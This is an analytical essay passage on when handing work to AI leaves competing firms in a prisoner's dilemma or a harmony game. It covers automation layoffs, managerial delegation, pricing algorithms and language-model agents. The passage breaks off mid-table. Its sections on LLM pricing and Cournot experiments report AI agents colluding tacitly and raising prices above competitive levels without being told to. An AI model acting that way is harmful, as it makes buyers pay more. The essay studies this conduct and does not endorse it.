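In the model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. A different worker does each task, so automating a task means laying off a worker. The firm then saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The laid-off worker recovers part of the lost wage from a new job or from transfers, such as unemployment benefit, but has less to spend, so the firms together lose l in sales. Competition spreads this loss evenly, so each firm loses l/N, including the one that made the layoff.

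In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the firms' product. If the wage is 100, a firm saves s = 70 per job it automates. The worker is 70 poorer and would have spent half of that on the product, so the firms together lose l = 35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that automated the job loses 5 and its six rivals lose 30 between them.

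In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (2026), the writer John Ganz reads the model as Marx's "coercive competition" in the language of conventional economics. In Marx's account, each firm has to cut costs to survive, and together the firms undermine the conditions they all need. Unlike Marx's version, the model gives a condition for when this happens.

### Three games from one set of equations

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas name only the prisoner's dilemma. The rest of the classification here follows from their profit equation but isn't theirs.

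Suppose first that every task is equally easy to automate. A firm then gains s − l/N from each job it automates, whatever its rivals do, which makes this the own gain g of the two-number test. The spillover x, added up over all the rivals, is l − l/N. If every firm automates fully, each ends up with g − x = s − l per job. Three cases are possible:

- If s is below l/N, automating loses money even for a firm that does it alone. No firm automates, and the owners are in a harmony game.
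- If s lies between l/N and l, every firm automates and every owner loses. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If s is above l, every firm automates and every owner gains. Each would gain even more if its rivals kept their staff, so this is deadlock, or a harmony game in the looser sense.

The next table keeps the wage at 100 and l at 35, and varies only the cost of AI:

| Cost of AI per job | Saving s | Gain from automating alone, two firms | Gain from automating alone, ten firms | Result for each if all automate | Game |
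|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | −7.5 | +6.5 | −25 | Harmony game with two firms, prisoner's dilemma with ten |
| 75 | 25 | +7.5 | +21.5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 70 | +52.5 | +66.5 | +35 | Deadlock |

The bottom row uses Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values and lies well outside the dilemma. Their introduction describes the case without integration costs as a prisoner's dilemma, but their formal result also requires s to be less than l. With these values, s is less than l only if AI costs more than 65 per cent of the wage. As AI gets cheaper, owners therefore enter the dilemma and then leave it.

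Extra competitors make the dilemma more likely because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. In the top row, up to three firms would all keep their staff. With a fourth, each firm's share of the loss falls to 8.75, less than the saving of 10, so all four automate and each loses 25 per job. A fourth firm that foresees this may stay out of the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also describe this case and point out that the threat of automation then protects the existing firms from competition.

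The size of l depends on what counts as the market. Workers might spend half their income on consumer goods in general, but not on motor insurance. If Ash's former claims handlers would have spent 2 per cent of their lost income on motor insurance, l is only 1.4, and the two insurers avoid this particular dilemma if s is any larger than that. Shops, landlords and restaurants would bear most of the lost spending. Two insurers can therefore gain from automation that is part of a dilemma among employers in general. If all employers count as one market and workers spend everything they earn there, l rises to 70, which equals s.

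### When each task is harder than the last

Firms usually automate the easy tasks first, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that each task costs more to integrate than the one before. A firm that has already automated a share a of its tasks pays ka to integrate the next one, where k is a constant. If k = 100, the first task costs almost nothing, the task halfway through costs 50 and the last costs 100.

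Each firm automates until the next task would cost as much to integrate as the firm would gain from it, which happens at the share (s − l/N)/k. If the firms chose together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at (s − l)/k. With the illustrative values and seven firms, competing firms automate 65 per cent of tasks, while 35 per cent would be best for the owners. As with Ash and Birch's partial delegation, the dilemma is now over how much to automate.

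Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't say when competing owners do better than they would with no automation at all, but their equations imply a condition. If all firms automate a share a, each owner gains (s − l)a − ka²/2 per job, which is positive as long as a is less than twice the best joint share. Competing firms stay under that limit only if s − l/N is less than 2(s − l), which means s must be greater than l(2 − 1/N).

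| Number of firms | Share automated | Owners' gain per job, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | 1.63 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.60 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

With very many firms, the threshold is 2l = 70, which equals s, so competition eliminates the owners' entire gain. The result is exactly zero only because of the chosen values. If AI cost 25 instead of 30, owners would keep a gain of 1.9, and at 35 they would lose 1.6. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say whether owners in a given market would gain or lose.

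The result also depends on integration being expensive. With very many firms and k = 50, firms automate everything, and owners gain 10 out of a possible 12.25. With k = 20, owners gain 25, and they would also choose full automation if they decided together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that competitive markets automate at twice the efficient rate with their illustrative values, but only if k is greater than s. They also warn that the absence of a gap doesn't make full automation harmless, since their comparison so far counts only profits.

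The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, l(1 − 1/N). With seven firms and k = 100, the tax is 30, which cuts automation from 65 to 35 per cent. If the government divides the revenue equally among the firms, each owner ends up with 6.13 instead of 1.63.

A voluntary pact would achieve less. If four of the seven firms agree to do what is best for the four, they automate 50 per cent, and each gains 2.75 per job. The three firms outside the pact still automate 65 per cent and gain 4.63 each. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also doubt that such a pact could be enforced, because firms can't see how much their rivals have automated, and a firm that has dismissed its staff can't easily reverse the decision when others retaliate.

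### Lower wages and owners who spend

In the model so far, wages are fixed, although mass layoffs should make it easier to hire people for less. Lower wages reduce the saving from automation and so discourage it. In one example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, again with seven firms and k = 100, wages fall by half a per cent for each per cent of tasks that the firms automate. Firms then automate 44 per cent of tasks instead of 65. The best joint level is 26 per cent, so they still automate more than is best for them jointly.

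However, that best joint level takes the wage as given. Layoffs also let owners pay their remaining staff less, and if owners choosing together count this, their best level under the same equations is 36 per cent. At 44 per cent they gain 10.4 per job, close to the maximum of 10.9 and far more than the 1.63 they get when wages are fixed. Falling wages remove most of the owners' dilemma. Workers' combined income falls by 46 per cent, about as much as with fixed wages, even though firms lay off fewer of them.

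The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' product. If they spend half, seven firms automate 61 per cent instead of 65, and the owners' gain rises to 5.4. But owners can't escape the prisoner's dilemma this way. Without integration costs, their spending makes up for the lost sales only if they spend at least l/s of their profits on the product. In the dilemma l is larger than s, so they would have to spend more than their entire profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect real owners to put most of their extra income into luxuries and savings, which does little for a supermarket or a mass-market insurer.

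### What happens to the lost income

The effect depends on laid-off workers staying poorer. If they immediately found equally well-paid jobs, l would be zero and firms would automate the amount that is best for them jointly. If the new jobs paid more, each layoff would bring rivals extra customers and firms would automate too little, as with the fraud-detection system that neither Ash nor Birch would buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that building data centres and power plants could create some better-paid jobs. They still expect a loss overall, because earlier studies found that people who lost their jobs earned much less for years afterwards.

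Suppose a policy lets workers recover 65 per cent of their lost income instead of 30 per cent. That halves l to 17.5. With k = 100 and very many firms, the owners' gain rises from 0 to 12.25 per job. If the workers' extra income comes from new jobs, nobody has to fund it. If it comes from transfers, the transfers cost 24.5 per job, twice what the owners gain.

A universal basic income wouldn't have this effect in the model. Someone with a wage of 100 and a basic income of 30 has 130 while employed. After a layoff they have 60, made up of the basic income and 30 recovered from elsewhere. Their income falls by 70, the same as without a basic income, so the layoff reduces the firms' sales just as much. Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that "the conclusion was embedded inside the assumption". He argues that a basic income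 would let people retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, and so recover more of their lost wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do limit their result to the design they modelled.

The evidence Santens offers doesn't settle whether basic income has that effect. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it didn't reduce overall employment and slightly increased part-time work. This counts against the fear that people would stop working, but it doesn't show that laid-off workers with a basic income go on to earn more than those without one.

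The model may also overstate how many people lose income, because it treats every automated task as a lost job. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, AI may take over many of the tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs. If an insurer automates a third of each claims handler's work and keeps all the handlers for more complicated claims, nobody's spending falls.

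The layoff figures for 2025 and early 2026 fit either view. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, sees no evidence that generative AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers. David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI companies, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say the problem may still be too small to detect.

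### More output for the same spending

In the basic model, AI does each task exactly as well as a worker, so automation makes production cheaper but doesn't increase it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more productive AI leaves the firms worse off. A firm that automates more than its rivals then produces more than they do and wins a larger share of customers' spending, which gives it a second reason to automate. When all firms do this, their shares stay the same. Total spending doesn't rise either, because in the model it depends on what workers earn, so the extra output lowers the price.

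For example, suppose each of seven firms takes in 150 per job before automating, k is 100, and AI produces a tenth more per task than a worker. This small improvement in the technology raises automation from 65 to 75 per cent and turns the owners' gain of 1.63 into a loss of about 1.8, leaving them worse off than if nobody had automated. We can't infer much about living standards from this loss because the welfare measure misses what people gain when the same money buys more, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge.

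The answer depends on whether spending on the firms' products would stay flat while output grew. Two recent forecasts combine large gains in output or productivity with heavy job losses. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, modelled AI that learns from workers and may then replace them. With US data, their model implies that productivity triples and employment falls by 23 per cent, with half of that fall in the first five years. The economics publication ProMarket describes a framework that predicts about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run, falling prices and the loss of about 20 million American jobs. If someone buys the extra output at prices that cover its cost, firms as a group can gain even while employment falls. But the new buyers may be richer people who want different things, in which case the gains may go to firms other than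 those that automated.

### Does the spending disappear or move?

Money that a firm saves on wages doesn't vanish. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht makes this point about a similar story from Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs bring down the US economy. He notes that when AI cuts the revenue of a software company such as ServiceNow, the company's customers have lower costs. Some prices fall and others rise, and he thinks a few companies exposed to AI are a poor guide to an economy in which healthcare, construction and government change much more slowly.

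Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept a version of this objection. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In an economy without frictions, the extra saving pushes interest rates down until other people borrow and spend the money. Total demand then stays the same, so there is no case for taxing automation on the usual efficiency grounds. They argue that demand does fall when interest rates are too close to zero to fall far enough, or when laid-off workers can't borrow against their future earnings. The first condition didn't apply at the start of 2026, when the Federal Reserve's target rate was above 3 per cent. The second is common, since few banks lend to people without a job.

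Their one-period model has no interest rate, so it can't show how much of the demand would return. Even if total demand recovered fully, that wouldn't protect every firm. A supermarket chain gains little if its former customers' money now pays for data centres, and it can't quickly switch to building them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to early signs of strain in the United States. Business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to growth in the first quarter of 2026, and households' savings rate fell to 3.6 per cent in March. These figures are weak evidence for their model, because investment would also lead growth if the spending had moved elsewhere, and a low savings rate means that households were spending more of their income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also propose a better test, which is whether profits fall in industries where many competitors lay people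 off at the same time, such as customer support. Cheaper technology normally raises profits or leaves them unchanged, so falling profits in those industries would be hard to explain without an effect like theirs.

### Adding the workers' losses

The classifications so far count only the owners' payoffs. Without integration costs, each owner gains 35 per job under the illustrative values, while the worker who held the job loses 70. With seven firms and k = 100, the owners gain 1.63 per job and the workers lose 45.5. Counting these losses doesn't change the game between the firms, because the workers don't choose how much to automate. But it means that an outcome every owner prefers to restraint is a net loss for owners and workers combined.

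Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also calculate how much automation a planner would choose if the planner gave some weight to workers' incomes. With the illustrative values, their formula implies that the planner would allow no automation if a dollar of workers' income counted at least half as much as a dollar of profit. If the two counted equally, the planner would reject even free AI, because owners would gain 65 per job and workers would lose 70. This calculation is too harsh on automation because it includes the owners' 35 in lost sales but leaves out the gain to customers, who get the same goods for 35 less.

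## Can the delegators lose while others gain, or the reverse?

The owners' payoffs leave out other groups, including laid-off workers and customers. What benefits owners often hurts customers. Rivals that undercut each other can be in a prisoner's dilemma while their customers benefit. If rivals' prices rise together, the owners can be in a harmony game at their customers' expense. Economists worked out both cases in the 1980s for firms that delegate to human managers.

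### Managers who chase sales

In the theory of strategic delegation, an owner hands decisions to a manager and gives the manager a goal other than profit. Vickers proposed this in a 1985 paper, reprinted in 1989. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* opens with Schelling's remark that people hire thugs to collect extortion money because a thug's threats are believable. Vickers then imagines a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. If the newcomer arrives, the monopolist earns more by tolerating it than by fighting, so the newcomer expects tolerance and enters. If the monopolist has handed control to a manager who enjoys a fight, the newcomer stays out, and the monopolist earns more than one that always seeks the highest profit.

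*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) applied the idea to firms that already share a market. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini) gives a version with simple numbers. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and each decides how much to make. The price is 1 minus their total output, so if they make 0.6 in total, the price is 0.4. An owner who delegates pays the manager a bonus for each unit sold as well as a reward for profit, so the manager produces more than one rewarded only for profit would. In the next table, the buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

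| | Output | Price | Owners' profits | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0.333 each | 0.333 | 0.111 each | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| One delegates | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.0625 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Both delegate | 0.4 each | 0.2 | 0.08 each | 0.32 | 0.48 |

For the owners, this is a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who delegates gets 0.125 instead of 0.111 if the rival does not delegate, and 0.08 instead of 0.0625 if the rival does. Both therefore delegate and get 0.08, although each would have got 0.111 if neither had delegated.

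The bonus is profitable only because the rival reacts to it. If one firm raised its output to 0.5 and the other stayed at 0.333, the price would drop to 0.167 and the first firm would earn only 0.083. But a rival that expects an output of 0.5 does best to cut its own to 0.25, which keeps the price at 0.25 and raises the first firm's profit to 0.125.

The owners' dilemma benefits buyers. When both owners delegate, buyers gain 0.098 and the owners together lose 0.062, so the total rises by 0.036. Like Schelling's hockey players, these owners would welcome a rule that binds everyone, such as a ban on sales bonuses, but that ban would make buyers worse off. If the owners agreed on it privately, competition authorities would have good reason to suspect a cartel.

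Owners can also reward a manager for beating the rival's profit. Fanti and colleagues' formulas then give each owner 0.094, still less than 0.111. The dilemma weakens if managers have more than a third of the bargaining power over their bonuses. Being the only owner who delegates then no longer pays, and mutual restraint also becomes stable. An owner who delegates to software sets the software's objective alone, so the version without bargaining fits AI better.

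In all these versions, the rival has to know the manager's incentives. If Birch can't tell how Ash has instructed its software, the instructions give Birch no reason to retreat. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) expects AI to make commitments easier to see, since firms can disclose which system acts for them and AI agents can identify themselves to each other. Commitments can take other forms besides a bonus, and *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) treats how fast a firm's pricing algorithm learns as a strategic choice of the same kind.

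### When firms choose prices

The result reverses if firms choose prices instead of quantities. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, analyse two products that buyers see as similar but not identical, such as two brands of coffee. With products halfway between unrelated and identical, their formulas give these figures:

| | Prices | Owners' profits | Buyers' gain | Total |
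|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0.333 each | 0.148 each | 0.296 | 0.593 |
| One delegates | 0.357 and 0.339 | 0.149 and 0.153 | 0.283 | 0.586 |
| Both delegate | 0.364 each | 0.154 each | 0.270 | 0.579 |

When firms compete on quantity, an owner wants an aggressive manager because the rival responds by producing less. When they compete on price, each owner instead penalises the manager for sales, because such a manager charges more and the rival's best response is to charge more too. Fershtman and Judd wrote that these incentives push the price "toward the monopolistic price". The products have to differ somewhat, because if they were identical, the cheaper seller would take every customer and undercutting would drive the price down to cost regardless of the managers' contracts.

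For the owners this is a harmony game. Delegating is each owner's best choice whatever the rival does, and both do best when both delegate. With delegation as the cooperative choice, the payoffs follow the order R > T > S > P. Each owner also benefits when the other delegates, unlike in a relabelled deadlock. An owner who stays out gains more from the rival's delegation than the rival does. Buyers, however, lose 0.026, more than twice the 0.012 that the two owners gain together. Proof that delegating firms are in a harmony game may therefore also be proof that their customers are paying more.

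Both results reverse if one firm supplies the other with something essential, as a telephone company does when it rents its lines to a competitor. Fanti and Scrimitore (2017), in *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing*, found that mutual delegation then benefits both owners when firms choose quantities but leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma when firms choose prices. The supplier earns money on everything its rival sells, so it gains under quantity competition, where the rival's manager pushes for more sales and orders more. Under price competition, the rival's manager is less aggressive and so sells and orders less, which hurts the supplier.

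### Transfers and harm that nobody pays for

When a price changes, most of what one side loses goes to the other. In the quantity example, mutual delegation lowers the price by 0.133. On the 0.667 units that the firms would have sold anyway, the owners lose 0.089 and the buyers gain the same amount. This transfer alone leaves society no richer or poorer. The total gain of 0.036 comes from the extra 0.133 units sold, which people value and which cost nothing to make. Owners earn 0.027 on these units and buyers gain 0.009.

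Other harm has no such counterpart, for instance the hours that Birch's staff waste on hopeless disputes from Ash's software. Because the spillover x doesn't distinguish the two, the same dilemma can be good or bad for society. Take the original dilemma, with g = 7 and x = 10, and suppose the 10 that each insurer loses consists of premium cuts to match its rival, or of wasted work, or of half of each:

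| How each insurer loses 10 | Insurers together | Policyholders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower premiums | −6 | +20 | +14 |
| Half lower premiums, half wasted work | −6 | +10 | +4 |
| Wasted work | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The insurers face the same prisoner's dilemma in every row and would sign the same pact not to delegate. That pact lowers everyone's combined payoff by 14 in the top row and raises it by 6 in the bottom row. With these numbers, the pact raises the combined payoff only if less than 30 per cent of the spillover reaches policyholders as lower premiums.

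Schelling's warning about such totals also applies here. Someone who cares more about tenants than about landlords can reasonably object to a rent increase, even if it is a pure transfer.

Competing for transfers can also destroy value. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" when people choose the preferences of the AI agents that bargain for them. Suppose a deal is worth 100 and two moderate agents split it equally. A tough agent facing a moderate one gets 80 and leaves it 20. Two tough agents fail to agree half the time, so each gets 25 on average. A tough agent does better against either kind of opponent, so both people choose one, and together they lose 50 on average. Nobody else receives that 50, so this prisoner's dilemma is bad for society as well as for the players.

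### An algorithm that sellers could refuse

Firms already use software to set prices. Researchers have worried that these algorithms learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms, which economists call tacit collusion. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when sellers can choose whether to use a pricing algorithm.

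Participants played in pairs as rival sellers. In each round, 60 computerised buyers each wanted one unit and would pay at most 4. The sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The cheaper seller sold to all the buyers, and sellers with equal prices shared them. If both charged 4, each earned 120 per round. Sellers who considered only the current round would have charged 2 or less.

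The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms. It starts at a price of 4. If the other seller undercuts it, it charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. A seller who keeps undercutting it earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105 per round, which is less than the 120 per round from cooperating. Participants practised against the algorithm first, and those who could use it also saw how profitable it had been in an earlier experiment.

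One hundred people set their own prices, another hundred could hand pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and a third hundred could take its advice and override it. Everyone played five games. After each round, the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing. The price that buyers paid on average was:

| | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Algorithm available, full handover | 3.16 | 2.72 |
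| Algorithm available, advice only | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Access to a collusive algorithm therefore lowered prices in the end, although full handover raised them at first. Sellers without it gradually learned to collude on their own. In the fifth game, buyers paid 0.40 less per unit where sellers could hand over fully, and 0.90 less where sellers could take advice, than in markets without the algorithm. Each seller earned 12 less per round in the first case and 27 less in the second. The sellers' losses equaled the buyers' savings, because every buyer buys one unit at any price up to 4.

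Yet the sellers who could hand over fully were in a harmony game, judging by their average profits per round:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival sets prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses the algorithm | 120 | 57 |
| Seller sets prices | 95 | 50 |

Sellers did better on average by delegating, whatever their rival did, and both did best when both delegated. In that case the price stayed at 4 and buyers gained nothing. But after the first game, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of pairs. Around half of all pairs had one seller with the algorithm and one without, and in a third of these the person kept undercutting the algorithm even though this paid less than cooperating. The algorithm's user then earned 21 per round, compared with 90 in the other mixed pairs. Participants who had been undercut in this way had reason to refuse the algorithm next time.

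Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to do better than the opponent. Suppose each seller values an outcome at its own profit minus half its rival's. On their profit figures, mutual delegation is then worth 60 to each seller, mutual manual pricing 25, using the algorithm alone 10, and pricing manually against a rival that uses it 66. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sellers refuse the algorithm. The dilemma arises once sellers subtract about two fifths of the rival's profit from their own.

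Companies may be less willing to give up money just to beat a rival, unless they reward managers for beating rivals. The experiment is still good evidence that simulations overstate the danger when they assume every seller adopts the algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about markets where most sellers already use it.

### Petrol stations and flats

Real markets look worse for buyers. Many German petrol stations started using pricing software around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had records of every price change but not of which stations used the software, so they inferred its use from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices. According to Normann and colleagues' summary, margins in two-station markets rose significantly when both stations used an algorithm, but were similar to those under human pricing when only one did.

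If margins are a fair guide to profit, a station loses little by adopting the software alone and gains if its rival adopts it too. This is close to a harmony game for the owners, but drivers pay more. Most of what drivers lose goes to the owners, since people can't easily drive much less when petrol costs slightly more. The study doesn't show how the algorithms raised margins. But it is evidence against the idea that they only made the stations more efficient, because then a station that adopted alone should have gained too.

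Competing landlords used the same company, RealPage, for software that recommends rents. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it used the landlords' private data to help them raise rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied American apartment buildings and found some efficiency gains, since landlords with pricing software cut rents faster in slumps and raised them faster in booms. They also estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists their study among the growing evidence that algorithms raise prices in practice.

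RealPage agreed to settle with the department in November 2025. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents and requires RealPage to change features that had discouraged landlords from lowering rents. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, and other companies separately agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million.

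If the allegations are right, the landlords were in a harmony game. Each gained from better recommendations and from its competitors charging more. Tenants bore the cost, and where a high rent left a flat empty, nobody received what the would-be tenant lost. The settlement lets landlords keep delegating but removes the shared data that linked their decisions.

A common supplier can also sustain cooperation that rivals can't easily sustain themselves. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, model an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, that makes everyone's choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can sustain mutual cooperation if it can make all the other players punish anyone who leaves. Without that power, the players still end up at mutual defection. Sellers who undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition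 law exists largely to keep them in it. Delegating to a shared intermediary with the power to punish would free them from it, and buyers would pay higher prices.

### Language models as sellers

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that these models reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). The wording of a prompt can also steer the models towards collusion.

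In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models choose quantities, as the managers did in the first example. Managers with sales bonuses had raised output, but the language models restricted it, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level. Delegation can therefore help or hurt buyers, depending on what the agent pursues and how it reacts to its rival.

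The models also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs, and those choices were close to the best available, so bad play alone doesn't explain the results. GPT-4 played well against rivals that followed fixed rules or responded only to the last round, which suggests that a firm wouldn't lose by being the only one to use it. This also looks like a harmony game for the firms, but the experiment can't confirm it because it had no human players for comparison.

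In markets with firms of different sizes, the middle-sized and large firms restricted their output most, while small ones sometimes produced more than the competitive amount and benefited from the others' restraint, like the free riders in Schelling's groups. Deshpande and Jacobson also found a remedy that required fairly little intervention. When a few of the largest firms had to choose the most profitable output given the others' latest output, prices fell back to the competitive level.

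Collusion between AI agents may also break down without a regulator. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience between pricing agents undermine it. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, proved that a single seller who goes back to pricing by hand can have a large effect. In their model, the cheapest seller gets all the customers. The returning seller earns no more than the median beforehand, and afterwards does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have done. The average price can then be at most (1 + ln N)/N of the maximum, where N is the number of sellers:

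| Number of sellers | Highest average price after one returns to manual pricing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% of the maximum |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 6% |

If five sellers return to manual pricing, the limit is about 9 per cent in a market of any size. This protects buyers well where there are many sellers, but hardly at all where there are only two, as in many local petrol markets. If the AI agents can tell which sellers have returned to manual pricing and adapt to them, prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

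## What has happened when rivals did delegate?

If Ash and Birch both hand their claims to software, an observer can infer that g is positive but learns nothing about x. The observer therefore can't tell from universal adoption whether the game is a dilemma or a harmony game.

Comparing firms that delegate with firms that don't can also mislead. If Ash delegates alone, it gets g and Birch gets −x, so Ash leads by g + x. With g = 7, its lead is 17 when x = 10 but only 2 when x = −5, so the adopter looks most successful where it harms its rival most. In a market with thousands of competitors, the spillovers fall on adopters and non-adopters alike, so the gap between them is roughly g, whatever the value of x.

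The quantity that matters is g − x, the difference between how everyone fares when delegation is widespread and how they would fare without it. Measuring it requires comparing whole groups or markets that have AI with ones that don't. The pricing experiment allowed this comparison because some of its markets had no algorithm. In the AI race that people played for money, every player could choose unsafe development, so there was no comparison group without that option.

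### A dilemma by construction

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the payoffs themselves. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this to test language models on 1,535 high-stakes stories. In one story, the strategy chief of one of two dominant AI platforms must decide whether to phase in automation with job guarantees or automate clients' work as fast as possible. If only one platform automates at full speed, it takes the market from the other. If both do, mass unemployment brings unrest and a high risk of emergency bans, leaving both worse off than if both had phased automation in.

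This is a prisoner's dilemma because Cobben and colleagues instructed an AI model, GPT-5.1, to write one. They first had the model mark every game that might fit each of a long list of AI risks, and told it to "be generous about game fit". It marked an average of three games for each of the 604 risks that involved several actors. It then wrote a story for each pairing of a risk and a game, with payoffs in the order that the game requires.

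The automation story could easily have had other payoffs. If the platforms expected to keep their profits despite the unrest, the same choice would be a deadlock. Cobben and colleagues left deadlock out of their six games because they consider it a variation on the prisoner's dilemma, although they note that it contains no dilemma. Their final set has 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 28 games without conflict. This design is reasonable because a test of AI models needs known payoffs, but the counts don't show how common dilemmas are.

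The benchmark is more informative about what happens when rivals let AI choose whether to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated 98 per cent of the time, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. Pairing different models lowered the rate of mutual cooperation by 13 percentage points on average, mostly to the disadvantage of the cooperative models. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, both models defected in 91 per cent of cases. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may choose differently. But a firm that lets an AI system decide whether to cooperate would need to know how that system treats rivals, including those that run a different model.

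### Three traders and an optional agent

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured real payoffs in a bargaining game. Three players traded coloured chips. Each colour had a different value for each player, and players didn't know each other's values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined it. Both parties to a swap could gain, because each could give up a colour that the other valued more.

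The experiment had 243 participants in 81 groups. Each group played one game with an Advisor that suggested moves, one with a Coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a Delegate that moved for the player. All three used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose on each turn whether to use the AI, and the other players couldn't see their choice. Zhu and colleagues compared these groups with 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay.

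Groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent of the highest total they could have earned. Groups with the Delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of AI). The Advisor and the Coach made little difference. Per person, the results for the Delegate were:

| | Share of the group's maximum earned by each player |
|---|---|
| Games without AI | 17.9% |
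| Delegate available, player used it for at least one offer | 20.1% |
| Delegate available, player never used it for offers | 21.8% |

Both kinds of player earned more than people in games without AI, but those who refused the Delegate earned most. If the two kinds of player were equally good at bargaining, delegating lowered a player's own earnings by 1.7 points and raised those of each of the other two players by about 3 points, since non-users gained 3.9 points and had 1.3 delegating opponents on average. If all three delegated, each would gain 2 × 3 − 1.7 = 4.3 points. Because g is negative and the benefit to the others is larger than the loss, this would be the prisoner's dilemma with too little delegation, like the fraud-detection system that neither insurer would buy.

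But the players chose whether to use the AI, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that better bargainers were more likely to play without it. Participants who preferred some form of AI found the game harder, and those who found it harder tended to earn less. If the non-users would have earned 2 points more than the users anyway, delegating raised a player's earnings by 0.3 points instead of lowering them, and there was no dilemma over money. The gain for non-users was also statistically uncertain (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction).

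Zhu and colleagues also report evidence against a large spillover. Players accepted nearly as many AI-written offers in Advisor games as in Delegate games, and those offers were about equally good. If good offers from AI had been enough to help everyone, non-users in Advisor games should have gained too, but they didn't.

### Was it a "social dilemma of adoption"?

Only 19 per cent of the participants preferred the Delegate for future games, while 44 per cent preferred the Advisor and 21 per cent wanted no AI at all. Zhu and colleagues call delegation a "win-win" in material terms because they think it benefits both the user and the rest of the group. They call the reluctance to use it a "social dilemma of adoption" because people dislike giving up control and their refusal leaves the group worse off.

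The two descriptions are compatible only if control is worth enough to change the sign of g. Suppose delegating earns the user 1 point and each of the other two players 2 points. What happens then depends on how many points a player would give up to stay in control:

| Value of control | Own gain from delegating | Result for each if all delegate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +4.5 | Harmony game, everyone delegates |
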